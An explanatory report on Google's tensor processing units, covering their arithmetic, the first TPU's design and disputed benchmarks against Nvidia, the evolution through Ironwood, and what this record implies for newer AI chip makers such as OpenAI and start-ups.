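# Google's Tensor Processing Units and Machine-Learning Cloud Services: What Their Record Implies for New AI Hardware Makers

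## What TPUs are and who the newcomers are

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs to run neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). A tensor is an array of numbers, and the chip is built to multiply large arrays. Google put the first TPUs into its own data centers in 2015, and TPUs are now in their eighth generation. Google trains its Gemini models on them. It also rents them out through Google Cloud, which sells computing and machine-learning services over the internet. In 2026 it began selling complete TPU machines for other companies' data centers.

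Most AI outside Google runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company that started out in computer graphics. Many firms have tried to win some of Nvidia's business, or at least to stop buying its chips. Google got further than most and published a good deal about how, so its record can help show which of Google's advantages a newcomer must reproduce, which it can buy, and which it can do without.

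### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of artificial neurons, and each neuron does a small sum. It multiplies every input by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing any negative value with zero. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, explain the arithmetic with three inputs and two neurons. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3:

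- Neuron 1, with weights 0.5, −1 and 1: (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 3
- Neuron 2, with weights 1, 0 and −1: (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × 3) = −1, which becomes 0

That makes six multiplications. If the six weights are arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns, the calculation except for its last step is one matrix multiplication. The outputs become the inputs to the next layer of neurons, and so on through the network.

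Training sets the weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, works out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference is using the trained network to get answers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that the six networks that made up 95% of Google's inference work in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each. The largest language models now have thousands of times more.

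Training runs for weeks on many chips at once and needs number formats that can hold both very large and very small values. Inference often has to be fast because a person is waiting for the response, but it usually works with less precise numbers. A newcomer may therefore start with inference alone, as Google did.

### Processors and memory

The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, can do this arithmetic a few operations at a time. For each step, the program specifies which values to fetch, what to do with them and where to put the result. The circuits that allow this flexibility use space and power even when the chip is repeating the same multiplication. A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies one operation to many numbers at once. GPU makers developed the design for drawing images, but it suits neural networks well and remains programmable for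 other tasks. On a TPU, a single instruction can start an entire matrix multiplication, in which numbers pass directly from one multiplier to the next without returning to storage. Sato and Young compare the CPU, GPU and TPU to printing a document one character, one line and one page at a time.

The TPU is an accelerator, a chip that does one class of computation, here neural networks, faster or more cheaply than a general processor. It is also an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for a single purpose. Google acknowledges that this specialization limits the TPU's uses. Google Cloud recommends TPUs for models that consist mainly of matrix computation and train for weeks or months, and GPUs for models with many custom operations that must run partly on a CPU.

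Fast arithmetic is useless if the numbers arrive too slowly. Memory bandwidth is the rate, in bytes per second, at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, and it is the reason that AI chips now carry expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Engineers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, give the rule for working out which limit applies in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook. Two times matter:

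- time for the arithmetic = operations ÷ operations per second
- time for moving data = bytes ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually compute and load data at the same time, so a job takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. The TPU v5e, a 2023 chip oriented toward inference, can perform about 240 operations in the time it needs to load one byte. Work that does fewer operations per byte leaves its arithmetic units idle some of the time.

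Multiplying a matrix of B rows and D columns (the inputs) by one of D rows and F columns (the weights) takes about 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, the chip must move 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights make up nearly all of those bytes, and the ratio is about B operations per byte. For a language model, B is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the chip processes together. The chip loads the weights once and reuses them for every token in the batch, so it needs a batch of about 240 tokens to keep its multipliers busy. With 24 tokens it would use a tenth of its arithmetic capacity, and with one token less than half a percent.

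The same calculation for Nvidia's H100, a GPU of the same period, gives a threshold of about 298. The two companies reached a similar balance with different designs. A newcomer with a more efficient multiplier will face the same limit unless it buys as much HBM or keeps the weights on the processor.

### From design to factory

Google and Nvidia both hire foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs, rather than owning chip factories. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google also relies on Broadcom, an American chip company, to turn its designs into something a foundry can make. Newcomers can hire the same kinds of companies if those companies have capacity for them.

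Architects first decide what the chip will do. Software engineers begin early on the compiler, the program that translates a neural network into the chip's instructions. Circuit designers write an exact description of the hardware in a specialized language, and verification engineers simulate it to find mistakes. The foundry uses the finished layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of circuitry onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Verification has to be thorough because an error found after this point can mean new masks and months of delay. The foundry then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Chips that pass testing go into packages, which are mounted on circuit boards.

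A large die is more likely to have a defect than a small one, and fewer large dies fit on a wafer. Sato and Young's rule of thumb is that, together, these effects make a chip with half the area cost about an eighth as much to make.

The costs incurred before manufacturing, such as engineers, software tools and masks, are design costs, and they are the same whether the company orders a thousand chips or a million. The company also has to spend this money based on a forecast. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, estimate that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. As a result, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, Vahdat, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that with each generation his engineers must judge what customers will want by the time the chip reaches them.

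### The program in dates

Google first discussed special chips for its data centers in 2006 but decided against them because, according to its engineers' 2017 paper, the few programs that could use such hardware could run on spare capacity the company already owned. In 2013, Google forecast that it would need to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognizing the speech. It began an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and bought GPUs for training in the meantime. The chip went from design to working in data centers in 15 months. In the slides *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google's engineers date the start of the project to 2014, which fits a decision in 2013 and deployment in 2015.

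| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Google decides to build its own inference chip |
| 2015 | The first TPU goes into service in Google's data centers |
| 2016 | Google announces the TPU on May 18, after more than a year of use |
| 2017 | The second generation arrives, the first that can train networks |
| 2018 | Google Cloud begins renting TPUs to customers; third generation |
| 2021 | Fourth generation |
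| 2023 | Fifth generation |
| 2024 | Sixth generation (Trillium) |
| 2025 | Seventh generation (Ironwood) |
| 2026 | Eighth generation, with separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i); sales of TPU systems begin |

A TPU system is the chips together with their racks, networking, storage and software. In April 2026, Alphabet's chief executive said that Google would start delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centers (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). By October, the head of Google Cloud had called system sales "a meaningful contributor" to its growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*).

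### Google as a newcomer, and those who followed

In 2013 Google was an entrant, an organization bringing out its first AI accelerator, though in hindsight the TPU looks like the natural product of a giant company. Nvidia's GPUs were the standard it had to beat, and few people expected a software company to make chips. Norman Jouppi, the engineer who led the project, recalled that Google was still hiring the team while the team was building the chip. Google still needs Nvidia. Pichai told investors in the same April call that Nvidia's GPUs are "a core part" of the accelerators Google offers.

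Google had work for the chip to do. When Jouppi (2016) announced the TPU in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, more than 100 teams at the company were using machine learning. This is captive demand, meaning computing work inside the designer's own company that is sure to use the chip. Newcomers since then differ most in how much captive demand they have.

Start-ups that make AI chips depend almost entirely on outside buyers. Some sell merchant chips, which anyone can buy, while others keep the chips and sell computing time on them. In their 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues recall that investors put $1.5 billion into 45 such companies within 18 months, and that investment later reached about $3 billion a year across more than 100. They credit the TPU with setting this off, though general excitement about neural networks would surely have drawn some of the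 money anyway. Jonathan Ross, who worked on the first TPU at Google, founded the chip start-up Groq, and at least one contributor to the DeepMind textbook has moved to another, MatX. Intel, the CPU maker, entered the market by acquiring start-ups. It had far more money than they did, but it also needed to win outside buyers.

The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and China's Alibaba have designed AI chips for their own large data centers. They can use a chip in their own services before any customer agrees to try it, then rent out the spare capacity, much as Google did.

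Some newcomers are AI laboratories that commission their own chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in 2025 that it was developing accelerators with Broadcom. A laboratory of that size needs a great deal of computing and knows which models it wants to run, but it has less experience designing hardware and running data centers and must buy much of that work from other companies.

### Two readings of the record

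Google's history can be read mainly as a warning that entering this market is very hard and that a company needs a great deal in place beforehand. Google had money, data centers, its own software and billions of users, and it still took about a decade to go from its first working chip to selling complete systems to outsiders. A newcomer without those things faces an established rival that has all the customers and will have brought out a better chip by the time the newcomer's first one arrives.

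On the other reading, any organization with enough demand of its own can start making its own chips, and the other things it needs can follow from that demand. Google already had money, data centers and software in 2006, when it turned the idea down. It went ahead in 2013 because it expected to do much more neural-network computing, and a team that was still hiring produced a working chip in 15 months.

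The readings all imply that a start-up with little money and no captive demand has poor chances. They differ on cloud companies and AI laboratories, where the question is whether a large buyer of computing can turn its demand into design skill, usable software and factory capacity at a tolerable price. The second reading can't be tested unless someone specifies how much demand is "enough", because any company's failure could be blamed on too little demand.

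Much of the evidence on TPU performance comes from Google's own engineers, so it also needs some care. The 2017 paper reports that the first TPU ran inference 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU of its day. Google's engineers chose the programs, the rival chips and the settings for that comparison. They explained their choices and used real programs from Google's services, so the results deserve to be taken seriously, but they are still a company's measurements of its own product. The 2026 review also comes from Google, where all four of its authors work, and it traces the gains in performance per watt using peak figures, which give the speed of a chip with every multiplier busy. As the arithmetic on memory shows, a chip can run far below its peak.

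Google's TPU program is a single case. It shows that a company in Google's position could build a chip program that survived, but not how many companies in the same position would have failed. It also can't show which of Google's advantages made the difference, since Google had them all at once. The later efforts at Amazon, Microsoft and the start-ups are the closest comparison group, but an imperfect one, because most of them began after 2015, when more companies were bidding for the same engineers and factory capacity.

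## The first TPU and why it beat general processors

### The forecast that changed Google's mind

In 2006 Google's engineers considered using GPUs, custom ASICs, or field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture, in the company's data centers. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "it's hard to improve on free," since spare servers could already do the work.

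In 2013, Google forecast that voice search could require it to double its data centers, so it could no longer rely on spare capacity that was effectively free. Designing a chip looked cheap compared with doubling the data centers with CPUs. Because Google could also buy GPUs, the team aimed for ten times their cost-performance. A twofold advantage would probably have been too small to justify the project, because Nvidia could have closed that gap while Google was still designing its chip.

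The team began with FPGAs, which need no masks or foundry order, but dropped them because the FPGAs of the time couldn't keep up with GPUs. Microsoft did choose FPGAs for its data centers, in a project called Catapult that went into service at about the same time as the TPU. Catapult's chip had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 MHz and drew 25 watts. The TPU had 65,536 narrower multipliers running at 700 MHz and typically drew 40 watts. Catapult ran image-recognition networks 2.3 times as fast as a server with two CPUs, whereas a TPU ran Google's image networks 40 to 70 times as fast as a single, somewhat newer CPU. The comparison is rough because the programs differed, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

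Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says the project began in late 2013 and the chip was being manufactured by late 2014. Jouppi told Sato and Young that the first silicon went into Google's servers with no bug fixes or mask changes. A new hardware maker can't plan on the same result, and one serious error in the first masks would have added months to Google's well-known 15-month schedule.

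### How the systolic array multiplies

Arithmetic accounts for little of the energy a CPU uses in a matrix multiplication. An 8-bit addition takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older 45-nanometer chip, according to Jouppi, and most of the energy goes into control circuits and into fetching numbers from on-chip memory and registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units. The TPU avoids most of those fetches with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbors on every clock cycle. Computer scientists proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, and a few builders of neural-network machines used them around 1990, so the idea was already public when Google adopted it.

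A grid of three rows and two columns can compute the two neurons from the earlier example, with inputs 2, 1 and 3. Each row handles one input and each column one neuron. First the weights move down from the top into their cells and stay there, with 0.5, −1 and 1 in the first column and 1, 0 and −1 in the second. Then the inputs enter from the left, each row starting one cycle after the row above it. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight and adds the sum from above. It passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

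| Clock cycle | Column for neuron 1 | Column for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | |
| 2 | 1 + (1 × −1) = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 + (3 × 1) = 3, finished | 2 + (1 × 0) = 2 |
| 4 | | 2 + (3 × −1) = −1, finished |

The results flow out of the bottom into accumulators, which hold running totals, and a separate circuit then changes the −1 to 0. Each new set of inputs can follow one cycle behind the last, so with enough sets, all six cells are busy from the fourth cycle on.

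The example grid fetched the input 2 once and used it twice. The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, so it uses each input 256 times per fetch, and partial sums move down the grid without returning to memory. Jouppi estimates that this cuts the energy spent on everything but arithmetic by more than a factor of ten.

The peak speed follows from the dimensions. The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, each performing two operations per cycle (a multiplication and an addition), and the clock runs at 700 million cycles a second:

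65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

That rate applies to 8-bit whole numbers. When weights and inputs are both 16 bits wide, the array runs at a quarter of the speed, about 23 trillion operations per second. Inference can usually use 8-bit numbers once the trained weights have been rounded, a step called quantization. An 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, which handles a much wider range of values. Using 8-bit multipliers let Google fit 26 times as many on its chip as there are on one die of the K80, the Nvidia processor it used for comparison, but it also meant the chip could not train networks.

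A bigger grid would not have helped. Software has to cut a matrix larger than 256 × 256 into tiles, and one of Google's programs used a 600 × 600 matrix, which took nine tiles and 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512 × 512 grid would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. The larger grid would be slower because most of its tiles would be partly empty.

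The rest of the chip feeds the grid. Buffers take up 37% of the chip's area and control circuits only 2%. The TPU has about a dozen instructions. The five main ones read inputs from the host server, read weights, multiply, apply the neuron's final function, and write results back. One multiply instruction can occupy the grid for thousands of cycles. Chip designers had mostly moved away from such elaborate instructions by the 1990s, and Jouppi said in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture* that he had never expected to go back to them.

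### Six programs against a CPU and a GPU

Google tested the chip on six programs from its own services, two for each of three types of neural network. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are plain layered networks like the example above. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process a sequence step by step, and Google Translate used one. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide the same small set of weights across an image or, in AlphaGo, a Go board. Google compared the chip with Intel's Haswell server CPU and the K80, both of which it had in the same data centers. Each K80 card carries two dies, and the speeds below compare single dies. The fourth column gives the maximum speed that memory bandwidth would allow, in trillions of operations a second, calculated from Google's figures.

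| Program | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU | Ceiling set by memory | Rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 92 (no limit) | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 92 (no limit) | 14.1 |

Google's headline figure of 15 to 30 times is an average of these results, weighted by how much each type of program ran. The weighted average was 15 times the GPU and 29 times the CPU. The TPU only tied with the GPU on LSTM1, but MLPs, which suited it well, made up 61% of the work. A company with a different mix of programs would have measured a different advantage from the same chip.

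The ceilings come from memory bandwidth. The TPU's weight memory delivers 34 billion bytes a second, while the grid can do 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second. With one byte per weight, the grid must use each weight about 1,350 times per load to stay busy. In an MLP or LSTM, the number of uses per load equals the number of requests in the batch. MLP0 handled 200 requests at a time, so memory limited it to 200/1,350 of the peak, or 13.6 trillion operations a second, counting multiplies and adds separately. It reached 12.3 trillion. All four MLPs and LSTMs ran into this limit.

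CNNs reuse their weights far more, and CNN0 came close to the TPU's peak speed. CNN1 fell far short because the grid sat idle while weights loaded for its four fully connected layers, and because other layers were too narrow to fill the grid's columns. Across the six programs, the TPU averaged 23% of its peak. It still beat the general processors because its multipliers took so little chip area and power that it could fit far more of them. Even a tenth of its peak of 92 trillion operations per second is more than three times the K80 die's peak of 2.8 trillion.

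The TPU's advantage grew when answers had to arrive quickly. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which limited how many requests a processor could collect into a batch. The K80 die met that deadline only with batches of 16, at 13,461 answers a second, while the TPU met it with batches of 200, at 225,000 answers a second. CPUs and GPUs have many features that raise average speed but make the time for any one request hard to predict, and the TPU has almost none of them.

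The deadline was real, but the size of the TPU's lead depends heavily on its exact length. With batches of 64, the K80 gave 36,465 answers a second with a response time of 8.3 milliseconds. If the developers had accepted a deadline 1.3 milliseconds longer, the TPU's lead on this program would have dropped from about 17 times to between six and eight times.

Google used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost because it would not publish what it pays for chips. With the host server's power included, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80 and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU. With the host's power subtracted, the ratios rise to 25 to 29 and 41 to 83 respectively, the source of the well-known "30 to 80 times." Google used the second measure to justify the project internally. That is reasonable for a company adding cards to servers it already owns, but a newcomer selling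 whole machines would have to quote something closer to the first. The TPU also saved little power at low load. Running CNN0 at a tenth of full load, it drew 88% of its full power, compared with 56% for the CPU.

### Nvidia's reply, and whether the test was fair

Google released the study on April 5, 2017 (Jouppi, 2017, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied five days later, objecting mainly to the K80's age. Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, and the company's Ian Buck told The Next Platform (*Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*) that research on deep learning with GPUs had not yet begun. Google answered that it had compared the TPU with chips it could buy for its data centers when it deployed the TPU. That is a fair defense of the study as a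 historical comparison, and cloud companies were still launching services on the K80 in September 2016.

Google had also switched off the K80's boost mode, which raises its clock from 560 to 875 MHz, because its servers lacked the power and cooling to run eight boosted dies. In a test on LSTM1, boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast and used 1.3 times as much power. That would have put the K80 ahead of the TPU on LSTM1, but it would have had little effect on the TPU's lead of 15 or 25 times on other workloads.

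A more important concession concerns the CPU. Google ran the CPU programs in floating point, although Haswell can also do 8-bit arithmetic. The one program that engineers converted to 8 bits sped up about 3.5 times. If all six had gained as much, Jouppi and colleagues calculate, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have been between 12 and 24 times instead of 41 to 83.

Huang's counterexample was the P40, a GPU with 8-bit arithmetic that Nvidia released in 2016. By his figures, the P40 ran inference 26 times as fast as the K80. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80, which made the P40 twice as fast as the TPU (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*). But the two figures come from different tests. Nvidia measured its 26 on GoogLeNet, a public image-recognition CNN, while Google's 13 matches the TPU's average over all six of Google's programs,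 most of which were not CNNs. On Google's own two CNNs, one of which descends from the same family as GoogLeNet, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80, so the two chips were probably about equally fast on image networks. Nobody published a test of the P40 on Google's MLPs, where having ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth should have helped it more.

As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* points out, the P40 also had a newer manufacturing process than the TPU (16 nanometers against 28) and a higher power rating (250 watts against 75). Even if the P40 was twice as fast, as Huang claimed, the TPU did about 1.7 times as much work per rated watt. Google's engineers calculated that a hypothetical TPU with the K80's faster graphics memory would have run about three times as fast while using ten more watts.

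On this evidence, Google's chip was more than ten times better than the GPU it could buy in 2015. Within about two years, its lead over Nvidia's best inference chip was at most a factor of two, and may have been gone. Google still gained a great deal because it was using its chips during those years. A newcomer launching the same chip in 2017 would have had very little advantage to offer customers.

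### What the team left out

Fifteen months was short for a first chip, and the team met the schedule mostly by declining to build things.

- **A card instead of a new computer.** The TPU plugs into an existing server, in the slot for a hard disk, and takes its instructions from the server's CPU. This made the chip easier to design and debug, but it spent a good part of its time communicating with its host: 76% of running time on MLP1, and 11% on LSTM0.
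- **Inference only.** Google bought GPUs for training, so the TPU needed no floating-point multipliers. Late in 2014, Jouppi recalls, the team realized that training had become the bottleneck, and began a second chip before the first was in service.
- **No support for sparse networks.** Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero, and a chip can save work by skipping them. Google postponed those circuits to save time.
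- **Ordinary memory.** The team used the DDR3 memory found in servers of the day. The engineers later named faster memory as the first thing they would have added with more time, and the second TPU had 30 times the bandwidth.
- **Existing software.** Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, its own programming framework, in 100 to 1,500 lines each. Once the TPU could run TensorFlow programs, developers could move a network over without rewriting it.

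These omissions were safe because Google knew its workload, though it misjudged part of it. In 2014 some at the company expected services to collect requests into batches large enough to keep the array busy. But developers cared more about quick answers, and LSTM1's team tightened its limit from 10 milliseconds to 7 when it moved to the chip. The TPU still worked well because it had so much spare arithmetic capacity and its timing was predictable. A design with less margin could have failed.

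### The gap a newcomer can find now

Google had an unusual opportunity in 2013 because the best chip on the market had been designed for other work, lacked 8-bit arithmetic and performed poorly on small batches. Nvidia had begun to fix both weaknesses by 2016, when it presented the P4 and P40 as chips for low-latency inference, so the start-ups that followed the TPU's announcement were pursuing an advantage that was already shrinking. Later entrants also face rivals that have adopted Google's ideas. Most accelerators now contain systolic arrays and high-bandwidth memory, according to the 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues.

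OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives a measure of the advantage that specialized chips still have. In tests that OpenAI presented in August 2026, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and cut response times by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6 (Hart, *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency*, 2026). OpenAI tested the chip on three openly available language models, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 (Free Press Journal, *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'*, 2026), and plans to put it into service by the end of the year.

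A margin of up to 1.9 times per watt is small compared with the first TPU's 14 to 16 times over the K80, counting host power in both machines. It may still be worth having, because a company with more demand than electricity can serve up to 1.9 times as many users from the same power supply. That would matter a great deal to OpenAI. But a margin of that size is harder to sell to a customer who must also change software, and Nvidia's next generation could erase it, as the P40 erased most of the TPU's lead.

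Jalapeño suggests that entering the market has become quicker. Its designers went from the circuit description to first silicon in nine months, and AI models wrote more than half of the core. Google's 15 months also covered architecture, testing and deployment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Start-ups still promise advantages on the scale of the first TPU's. Tensordyne advertises that its Napier chip will produce 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, as Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Tensordyne's 3nm Napier AI Chip Promises 13x Higher Token Throughput Than Blackwell*. The record gives reason to doubt this promise, because Google achieved a similar ratio against a chip with no 8-bit arithmetic, and Blackwell has no comparable weakness.

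*The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) gives a general reason to expect smaller gaps. Designers gain from specialization by arranging a limited number of transistors better for one problem, and the paper argues that these gains diminish once transistor counts stop growing. Jouppi and colleagues counter in their 2026 review that the peak performance of TPU supercomputers rose 3,600-fold from 2017 to 2025. Most of that increase came from building larger machines that use more power. Google linked 36 times as many chips, and the machine's power rating rose 123-fold, so performance per watt rose about 29-fold, partly because of finer manufacturing. A 29-fold gain in eight years still doesn't look like a wall. But it compares Google's chips with its own earlier ones, and an entrant has to beat rivals that have been improving over the same years.

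Multipliers are also no longer the scarce part. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Google has prioritized memory capacity, bandwidth and efficient inference in successive TPU generations. Memory bandwidth limited the 2015 chip on four of its six programs, and most of a newcomer's rivals now use high-bandwidth memory as well.

An outsider could still find a kind of work that existing accelerators do badly, but would need to know what large users run. In 2016, nine papers at a leading computer-architecture conference proposed hardware for neural networks. All nine dealt with CNNs, the networks that were winning image-recognition contests, and only two mentioned any other type. But CNNs were about 5% of the work in Google's data centers.

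## One chip design carried through changing AI models

In 2014 Google's engineers knew which networks the company was running, but they also needed to know which ones it would be running several years later. Every designer of a specialized chip has this problem. A chip takes two to three years to reach service, and the 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues assumes that a TPU then works for six years. A chip that a newcomer starts designing now may therefore still be in use in 2035. Researchers published the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only nine years ago.

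Google kept most of the TPU's design even as neural networks changed quickly. After Google announced the chip in 2016, skeptics warned that a chip tailored to the networks of the day would soon be out of date.

### How fast the models changed

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, measured the percentage of Google's TPU use that went to each type of network:

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
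|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61 | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Recurrent networks, including LSTMs | 29 | 21 | 29 | 2 |
| CNNs | 5 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Transformers | – | 21 | 28 | 57 |

By 2026 Transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, and recurrent networks less than 0.5%. Comparing this with 2016, when MLPs made up 61% of the work, somewhat overstates the change, because the 2016 figure covers inference rather than training. But Transformers' share also grew within each kind of work, from nothing to 28% of inference by early 2020 and from 57% to 74% of training after 2022.

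A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, and each step depends on the one before. A Transformer processes a whole passage at once, computing how strongly each word relates to the others, mostly by multiplying matrices. Because these calculations can run in parallel, developers could train Transformers on far more text. Fifteen months after the Transformer paper came out, these networks made up 21% of Google's TPU work. A chipmaker that had started designing for them on the day of publication would still have needed another nine to 21 months to deliver a chip.

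Google did not build special circuits for recurrent networks, though doing so would have been reasonable. In 2016 these networks made up 29% of the TPU's workload, and one of the two LSTMs in Google's first study ran no faster on the TPU than on a GPU. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such circuits would have been of little use once recurrent networks fell out of favor.

Individual networks changed as well. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, and its weights grew 4.2-fold. That model ran on all five TPU products of the period.

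### The parts that lasted

Google designed TPU v2, its first training chip, before the Transformer existed. According to the 2026 review, every training TPU through Ironwood has kept the same basic layout. In later generations Google mostly made the same parts larger, faster or more numerous. The speeds below are peak figures for 16-bit numbers.

| Training TPU | Year | Trillion operations a second per chip | HBM bandwidth (GB a second) | Operations per byte loaded | Chips in the largest pod |
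|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 66 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 137 | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 229 | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 166 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 316 | 9,216 |

A pod is a set of TPUs that Google's own chip-to-chip network joins into one supercomputer.

Each chip has two large processors, or TensorCores. A single huge core would have needed long wires, which slow signals down, while many small cores would have left programmers to divide the work among them. XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, has been able to present the two cores to the programmer as one since the fourth generation of the chip. By contrast, Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 processors that each run 32 streams of instructions.

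The TensorCores contain systolic arrays like the first TPU's, though smaller at first, with 128 rows and 128 columns. The peak speed of TPU v4 follows from its eight arrays and its clock rate of 1,050 million cycles a second:

8 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 1,050,000,000 ≈ 275 trillion operations a second

Ironwood went back to 256 rows and columns and added a spare row, so a chip with a defect in one row can still be used.

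A vector unit beside the arrays applies one operation to a long row of numbers at a time. It does everything that isn't matrix multiplication, such as the function at the end of each neuron and the rescaling steps that keep numbers within bounds. Because it is programmable, it can run the unfamiliar steps in a new kind of network without new circuits. Each register in the unit held 128 by 8 numbers in TPU v2 and holds 256 by 16 in Ironwood.

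For TPU v2, Google also chose an unusual 16-bit number format called "brain float". A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a fraction, which sets its precision. The standard 16-bit format has 5 bits of exponent and 10 of fraction, while brain float has 8 and 7. Brain float is less precise, rounding 1.005 to about 1.0078 where the standard format gives about 1.0049. But training also produces tiny corrections, and the standard format rounds a correction of 0.00000001 to zero, while brain float can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸. Google had found that networks tolerate imprecise numbers better than small numbers rounded to zero. The chip adds its products in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't pile up. Most narrow formats that other companies introduced later also favor the exponent.

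HBM, which replaced the ordinary memory that had held back the first TPU, has also lasted, but its bandwidth has grown more slowly than the chips' arithmetic speed. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, HBM bandwidth rose about tenfold and 16-bit speed about fiftyfold. By the rule in the DeepMind textbook, TPU v2 needed a batch of about 66 tokens to keep its multipliers busy when it read 16-bit weights from memory, and Ironwood needs about 316. The design has survived partly because Google found enough work to fill the larger batches.

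A CPU has circuits called caches, which hold data the program is likely to need next. A TPU's TensorCores have no caches. Instead, XLA decides in advance when each block of numbers moves between HBM and the chip's own memory, and it packs the instructions for all the units into one long word. Ironwood's word is more than 50% longer than TPU v2's. A CPU maker could hardly make such a change, because its customers expect old programs to run unaltered. Google can change the instructions with each generation because it recompiles its programs.

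The SparseCore is the part whose purpose changed most. Google built it for recommendation models, which choose advertisements, search results and videos. These models keep large tables with a row of numbers for every word or item, and each training example looks up only a few rows. The tables can total several terabytes, so Google spreads them over many chips. The lookups are mostly small, scattered reads, which the matrix units do badly. SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and power. A recommendation model on TPU v4 ran five to seven times slower when it kept its tables in the host computer's memory and did not use the SparseCores.

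As recommendation models became a smaller share of the workload, Google's engineers also began using the SparseCores to help train Transformers. Chips that train a Transformer together must constantly combine their partial results, and the SparseCores can do this while the TensorCores keep multiplying. The SparseCores suited this work because they were programmable and already had their own access to memory and to the links between chips.

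Jouppi and colleagues point out that other makers of training chips have since adopted TPU v2's systolic arrays, vector units, software-controlled memory and HBM. That supports their view that these design choices were good, though they were judging their own design after seeing which parts had lasted. It also means that a newcomer can copy the choices.

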